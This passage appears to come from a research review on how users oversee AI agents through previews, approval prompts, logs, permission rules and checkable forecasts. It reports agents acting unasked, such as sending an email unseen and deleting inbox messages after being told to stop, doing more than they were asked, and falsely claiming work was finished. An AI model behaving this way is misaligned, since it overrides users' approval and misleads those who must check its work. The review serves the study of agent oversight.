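The researchers measured calibrated trust by comparing people's answers with the quality of the plan, not with the outcome. Trusting the credit card plan therefore counted as a mistake, even though that plan usually worked, and trusting the trip plan counted as correct, even though that plan nearly always failed.

Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. They had just learned how and earned a small bonus for each good plan, so people at work may edit less. Their changes did not reliably help. Editing raised the success rate for the currency task from 0% to between 10% and 13%, but it lowered the rate for the alarm task from 95% to 75% when the agent carried out the plans automatically. Across all six tasks, the four groups got correct results between 47% and 56% of the time, with no significant difference.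 Editing also made the work more mentally demanding and frustrating, and it did not make people's trust better calibrated.

### Previewing a single action

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) studied what happens when an agent gives no preview of its actions. Twenty computer science students did five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. The students rated each task from 1 to 5.

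| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check files before a submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent the email without showing it to the students first. All 20 students raised this in their comments, and 18 wanted a preview. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret, in which users accept the quality of the work but regret that the agent acted without their approval. One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still expected the agent to stop for a review. So a user who tells an agent to send a message hasn't necessarily approved text they haven't seen.

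The researchers argue that high stakes alone don't explain the low trust, because students trusted the agent with the submission check, where a mistake could affect a grade. But in that task the agent only identified the right file and left the submission to the student, so the researchers are comparing an action with advice. The email also had the lowest rating for success, which may explain some of the low trust. Nobody saw a preview, so the study shows that people want one but not that they would use it to catch mistakes.

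Overstepping can also damage trust when an agent starts work unasked. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three degrees of initiative: preparing material in the background, suggesting something for review, and carrying it out without further confirmation. In a scenario-based study of 30 people, trust fell sharply after a single case in which the agent's degree of initiative didn't match what the person wanted, even though the outcome was correct. Trust did not necessarily recover when the agent returned to the preferred degree. The researchers also had language models rate trust in simulated interactions. Those ratings mostly depended on the quality of the work and hardly changed when the agent overstepped, so a developer who tests an agent only on simulated users could miss this problem.

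A preview helps only if it shows what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. In the workshop example, the user couldn't see the mistake from "Send update to workshop list" but would easily see it from "Email 85 people, 73 more than have signed up."

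Some survey evidence seems to favour concrete previews. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 software developers who use coding agents. Those who inspected diffs (line-by-line views of the changes to a file) were less likely to approve four kinds of risky action without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. However, two of the four, reading secrets and accessing personal data, change no file and so produce no diff. Developers who inspect diffs may simply be warier of these actions.

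### Progress reports and records

Progress reports are less useful when they rely on the agent's own account of its work. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 41% of developers said agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken. Salerno and colleagues surveyed 115 software practitioners, and 62.6% sometimes doubted that agents were doing what they claimed. A report compiled from a log of the agent's tool use would avoid part of this problem. In the workshop example, the mail program would supply the number of messages sent, and the agent couldn't leave it out.

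A log also reveals side effects. Eight of the 20 students were surprised that OpenClaw, when asked to plan two days, had saved the schedule as a file. Pochampally and colleagues propose a running list of the files an agent touches, which would let users notice such changes without approving each one. Such a list can get too long to read, however. Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey reported logging or auditing what their agents did.

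To undo a change, the user needs the earlier version as well as a description of the change. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed relied on backups and on Git, which stores earlier versions of a project, to recover from mistakes. Backups let the user approve file edits with less care, but they don't help when an agent sends a message or reveals a password.

### Whether approval becomes automatic

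Coding agents often stop to ask for permission to run a command or change a file. Salerno and colleagues asked practitioners how they handle these requests. Of the 107 who answered, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

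In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review. By type of action, the rate ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for accessing the internet or connected tools. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, only slightly fewer than the 67% of other developers. Doing so was more common among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice than among those who didn't (70% compared with 43%), and the difference remained after the researchers allowed for how much developers used agents. Both surveys rely on people's descriptions of their own behaviour, which probably make them look more careful than they are.

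Usage data suggest the same but are harder to interpret. Salerno and colleagues cite a report that users of Anthropic's Claude Code approve 93% of permission prompts. Suppose five of an agent's 100 requests are harmful. A user who rejects those five and two harmless ones approves 93%, but so does a user who rejects seven at random and probably lets through four or five of the harmful ones. To tell these users apart, researchers need to know which requests people should have rejected.

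*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an experiment in which 113 people with no professional software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected every action, and a second had a model review the actions. The third set a standing rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

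The standing rules gave the weakest protection. The 35 people in that group set four rules each and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, so most decisions came back to them one at a time. Together they faced 245 overreach actions, meaning actions they hadn't asked for, and blocked about 40% of them. Of the 148 that went ahead, participants approved 133, and the other 15 fell under an "allow" rule. The group that judged every action blocked about 60% of the overreach and approved the rest, while the model's review blocked about 54%.

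The standing rules did worst even though people who used them saw fewer prompts (10.9 on average, compared with 18), so fatigue doesn't explain the result. These people may have felt that their rules had already dealt with the risk, but Yan compared whole designs, so the experiment can't isolate the cause. Some participants may also have approved an extra action because they liked it, which the experiment counts as a failure. Eighteen prompts are also too few to show the effects of months of use. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes users who allow every action in advance because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts per session. Automatic approval was a contributing factor in 80 of the paper's 290 reports.

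Approving actions in advance isn't always careless. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. These users seem to have replaced approving each action with monitoring the agent. That can work for a long programming task, where a mistake takes time to do damage, but not for an email, which is sent before the user can interrupt.

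### Forecasts that a program can check

A preview of an action's effect is a prediction, so it can be wrong. In *ANTE*, Ge, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents to predict the results of their actions. Before each action, the agent writes a one-sentence summary of the situation, a forecast, and a decision to "trust" the forecast or "abstain" from committing to it. The forecast covers whether the command will finish without an error and, if the action runs a test, whether the test will pass. After the agent acts, a program compares the forecast with the actual result.

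In the paper's example, the agent has to fix one failing test out of 242. It predicts that changing a function's output would fix this test but break other code that uses the function, and that adding a default value would let all 242 tests pass. It adds the default value, and all the tests pass as predicted.

When a test gives a clear result, training rewards the agent by α if it trusted a correct forecast and penalizes it by γ if it trusted a wrong one. Abstaining has a small fixed cost. Ge and colleagues set the penalty from a target accuracy q:

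γ = α × q / (1 − q)

If α is 1 and q is 0.8, the penalty is 4. An agent whose forecasts are right 85% of the time then gains 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 4 = 0.25 on average by trusting them. At 75%, it loses 0.25 on average, so it does better to abstain if abstaining loses it only 0.1. The agent therefore has a reason to write "trust" only when its forecasts are reliable, whereas a chatbot may lose nothing by writing "I'm sure".

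The largest agent's forecasts improved from 44% correct to 69% correct during training. It solved 57.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, compared with 51.0% for an agent with matched training that made no forecasts.

Ge and colleagues left the one-sentence summary out of the rewards because nothing checks it. Nothing checks an agent's stated reason either. "I'm adding a default value because it is the safer fix" can sound equally convincing whether or not the change breaks something. A forecast such as "All 242 tests will pass" can be checked, because it is wrong if a single test fails. After 100 such forecasts, a user can count how many were right, and this kind of measured record could replace a model's stated confidence. She doesn't need to know whether the words faithfully describe how the agent chose the action.

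This record has limits. The agent chooses which tests to run, so it can correctly predict the result of a narrow test and still break something the test doesn't cover. A correct forecast also doesn't show that the user wants the action. In the workshop example, "The server will accept all 85 messages" could be correct even if the user didn't want them sent. For a single irreversible action, the user can check the forecast only when it is too late to stop the action. Beforehand, she can rely only on how earlier forecasts turned out, and a good record on software tests is weak evidence about emails.

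Ge and colleagues tested the agents on programming and reasoning problems, without users. None of the experiments by He, Pochampally, Yan or their colleagues scored an agent's forecasts and showed people the record. The closest evidence comes from the experiment on the simulated infantry robot's predicted outcomes, which measured people's understanding but not their approval of actions. A direct test would give two groups the same proposed actions, some of them harmful. One group would see the agent's reasons, and the other would see its forecasts and how often similar forecasts had come true. Researchers could then compare how many harmful and harmless actions each group approved.

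### When the agent departs from what it announced

An announced plan informs the user only if the agent keeps to it. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues approved an action and then saw the agent do something different. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but it started deleting messages from her inbox and kept going when she told it to stop.

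Agents also often do more than users ask. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, run in August and September 2026, 51% of developers said they had stepped in because an agent changed more than they had requested. An agent can exceed a request without breaking an announced plan, since it may not have announced one. But a user whose agent exceeds her requests can't assume it will keep to a plan she approves.

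Occasional lapses also add up over a long plan. If an agent kept to each approved step 98% of the time, and its lapses were independent, it would follow an entire ten-step plan only 82% of the time.

Designers can make an approval binding by enforcing it with software outside the agent. In the workshop example, the mail program could refuse to send the message if the recipients differ from the list the user approved. Yan built a program that sits between an agent and its tools and allows, blocks or queries each request according to the user's rules. To apply the rules, it uses a language model to identify what each tool does from the tool's description. On 100 tools it had not seen before, the model matched the full set of human labels for what a tool does in 69% of cases, and the main label in 90%. A tool with a misleading description could still get past the rules.

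Strict enforcement also stops an agent from adapting, as it did for the robot that locked in its grasp when a handover began. If the room is taken on Thursday, the agent has to come back to the user with a new plan. In Wu and colleagues' survey of developers, 59% of those who had stepped in because an agent changed more than they requested wanted it to check with them when it departed from the plan, compared with 34% of the others. Each check-in adds another prompt, so a designer might require them only when a departure changes what the user agreed to, such as a higher price or a new recipient, and let the agent reorder harmless steps by itself.
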